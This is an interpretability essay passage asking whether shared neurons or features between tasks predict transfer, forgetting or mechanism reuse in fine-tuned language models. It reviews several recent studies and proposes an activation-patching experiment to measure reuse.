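The effect of a shared neuron depends on how training changes it. A simplified case makes this precise. Suppose a feed-forward block's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector, and one training step on task A changes only the output vectors. Let aᵢ be neuron i's activation on an example of task A and bᵢ its activation on an example of task B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to the block's output. The step changes neuron i's output vector by −η aᵢ g_A, where η is the learning rate. Adding up the effects of these changes on task B gives

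change in B's loss ≈ −η × (Σ aᵢbᵢ) × (g_A · g_B)

The first bracket is a graded overlap. It is zero if no neuron is active in both tasks, and a neuron whose activations have opposite signs in the two tasks reduces it. The second bracket, g_A · g_B, measures whether changing the block's output in the same direction lowers the loss on both tasks. For example, with the overlap fixed at 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, training on A lowers B's loss by 0.015 if g_A · g_B is 0.5, raises it by 0.015 if the product is −0.5, and doesn't change it if the product is zero.

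The formula covers only the first step and one layer, but it explains how overlap can accompany transfer in one study and interference in another. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on others, and performance on most of the others fell. It tended to fall more when the two tasks shared more of their 400 highest-scoring components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the loss. That supports a causal explanation, but freezing any components limits how much the model can change. To show that sharing matters, the recovery would have to be larger than the recovery from freezing the same number of unshared components.

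Interference also depends on how secure the old behaviour is. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats a model's factual knowledge as a memory in which each subject has a key, a vector used to look up the answer. Learning that Bergadena, an invented place, is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the similarity between the two keys. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy only if the push is larger than Italy's lead over the other answers. A random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" has a key unlike Milan's, so learning its location does much less damage. The experiments used four kinds of name for the new subjects, and ranking them by key similarity in the base model gave the same order as ranking them by the forgetting they caused. A random ordering would match one time in 24. This is good evidence that overlap can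 predict interference before training, though overlap here means the degree of similarity between the keys of different facts, not a count of shared neurons.

In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a toy network. They generated data from known features and trained the network on a sequence of tasks, mixing in some examples from earlier tasks to limit forgetting. The tasks used separate features, but the network had too few dimensions to keep all the features apart. It had to represent 50 features in 9 dimensions in one version and in 5 in another. All the overlap between tasks therefore came from features sharing directions, much as unrelated tasks can share polysemantic neurons.

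They measured a feature's strength as the length of the vector that the network produces when only that feature is present. They measured its overlap by projecting every other feature's vector onto its direction and summing the squared results. Weak features with high overlap lost the most strength over time. Strong features changed little, even with high overlap, and some grew slightly stronger as overlap increased. Overlap alone therefore did not determine forgetting. The result is limited because they measured feature strength, not accuracy, and the equation they fitted varied between runs, although the main pattern was stable.

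This suggests measuring task overlap together with how much each task depends on the shared neurons and how confidently the model answers the old task correctly. Two pairs of tasks with the same Jaccard index could have very different amounts of interference.

### Overlap and transfer without reuse

Even if overlap predicted transfer perfectly, that wouldn't show that the model reuses a mechanism, because one task can prepare a network for another without providing anything specific to reuse. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained networks to memorise random pairs of inputs and outputs, then trained them on a different random set that had no rule in common with the first. In one pattern they found, each epoch of training on the first set saved about one epoch on the second. They attribute part of the gain to the size of the weights in the last layer,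 an effect they call trivial.

Circuits that share components don't necessarily perform the same computation either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports pairs of variants of the same task where each variant's circuit failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on the other variant, by a margin larger than resampling noise. The circuits may share components that handle the input and output but differ in the steps between them, or a shared component may behave differently in each variant.

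As in the ten-neuron example, disabling shared neurons doesn't resolve this. In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024), suppressing the neurons identified for one of eight tasks lowered average accuracy from 56.8% to 13.8% on that task and from 56.8% to 26.8% on the others. Accuracy on a two-label sentiment task dropped to 3.3%, which suggests the model had stopped giving valid answers. The method selects neurons by their gradients at the markers that separate parts of a conversation, which could favour neurons that control the format of a reply.

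No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether overlap in the base model predicts which mechanism fine-tuning will reuse. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance* comes closest, but its outcome measure is the loss of performance on another task. Zhang and colleagues predicted which dictionary features would change during fine-tuning, but a feature can change without being part of a reused mechanism.

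Wang and colleagues provide some evidence about reuse, but not about whether overlap predicts it. They found skill neurons with soft prompts, then trained the same model in two other ways, by adding small new layers or by adjusting only its constant terms. Adding noise to the skill neurons damaged these models too. But both methods keep the neurons' weights fixed, so the trained model is likely to rely on existing neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning can change those weights, so it might build a new mechanism.

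### A test of reuse

A direct test needs tasks where reusing a mechanism and building a new one would have different effects. Suppose a base model can add two whole numbers but can't reliably classify their total as odd or even. Fine-tuning could teach it to compute the total and check whether it is even. It could also teach a shortcut that skips the total and checks whether the two numbers are both odd or both even, since the total is even in exactly those cases.

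To tell these apart, the researcher gives the base model an addition prompt with a total of 9, records a middle layer's activations, and copies them into the fine-tuned model while it processes an odd-or-even prompt with a total of 8. If the new task uses the base model's representation of the total, the answer should change from "even" to "odd". As a control, the researcher copies activations from an addition prompt with a total of 10, which should leave the answer "even". If the answer changes in 70% of cases with odd totals and 10% with even ones, the reuse score is the difference, 0.60. The addition prompts should vary which of the two numbers is odd, and the test should cover several layers, because a late layer may contain only the final answer. Because the test copies a whole layer, the score isn't biased toward either neurons or dictionary features.

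Thirty pairs like this would be enough for a first comparison. Each pair would consist of a new task, an existing task and a value that both might compute. Some pairs should have similar wording but different computations, and others the reverse. Before fine-tuning, the researcher would calculate each pair's overlap in whole neurons, in neurons split by sign and in dictionary features, using the same layers, prompts and attribution method. The base model should perform above chance on the new task, because otherwise the attribution scores will measure little.

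Researchers should measure overlap at several cutoffs, such as 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, with a separate chance level and same-task ceiling for each type of unit. The same percentage can mean very different things for neurons and features, so they should compare whole curves across the cutoffs rather than single points. They should also repeat the feature scores with SAEs trained from several seeds, because *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* found that features just below the cutoff caused much of the disagreement between training runs.

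After fine-tuning on each new task with several seeds, the researcher would measure reuse and, separately, any change in accuracy on the existing task. Kendall's τ between the overlap ranking and the reuse ranking would measure how well each overlap score predicts reuse. The scores should also have to predict reuse better than simpler measures, such as task type and the similarity of the prompts' sentence embeddings.

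Three types of unit at five cutoffs give 15 scores, so one may do well by luck. With 30 pairs, the τ of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the best of 15 independent useless scores would average about 0.22. The researcher should therefore choose the cutoff for each type of unit on some of the tasks and compare the units on the others.
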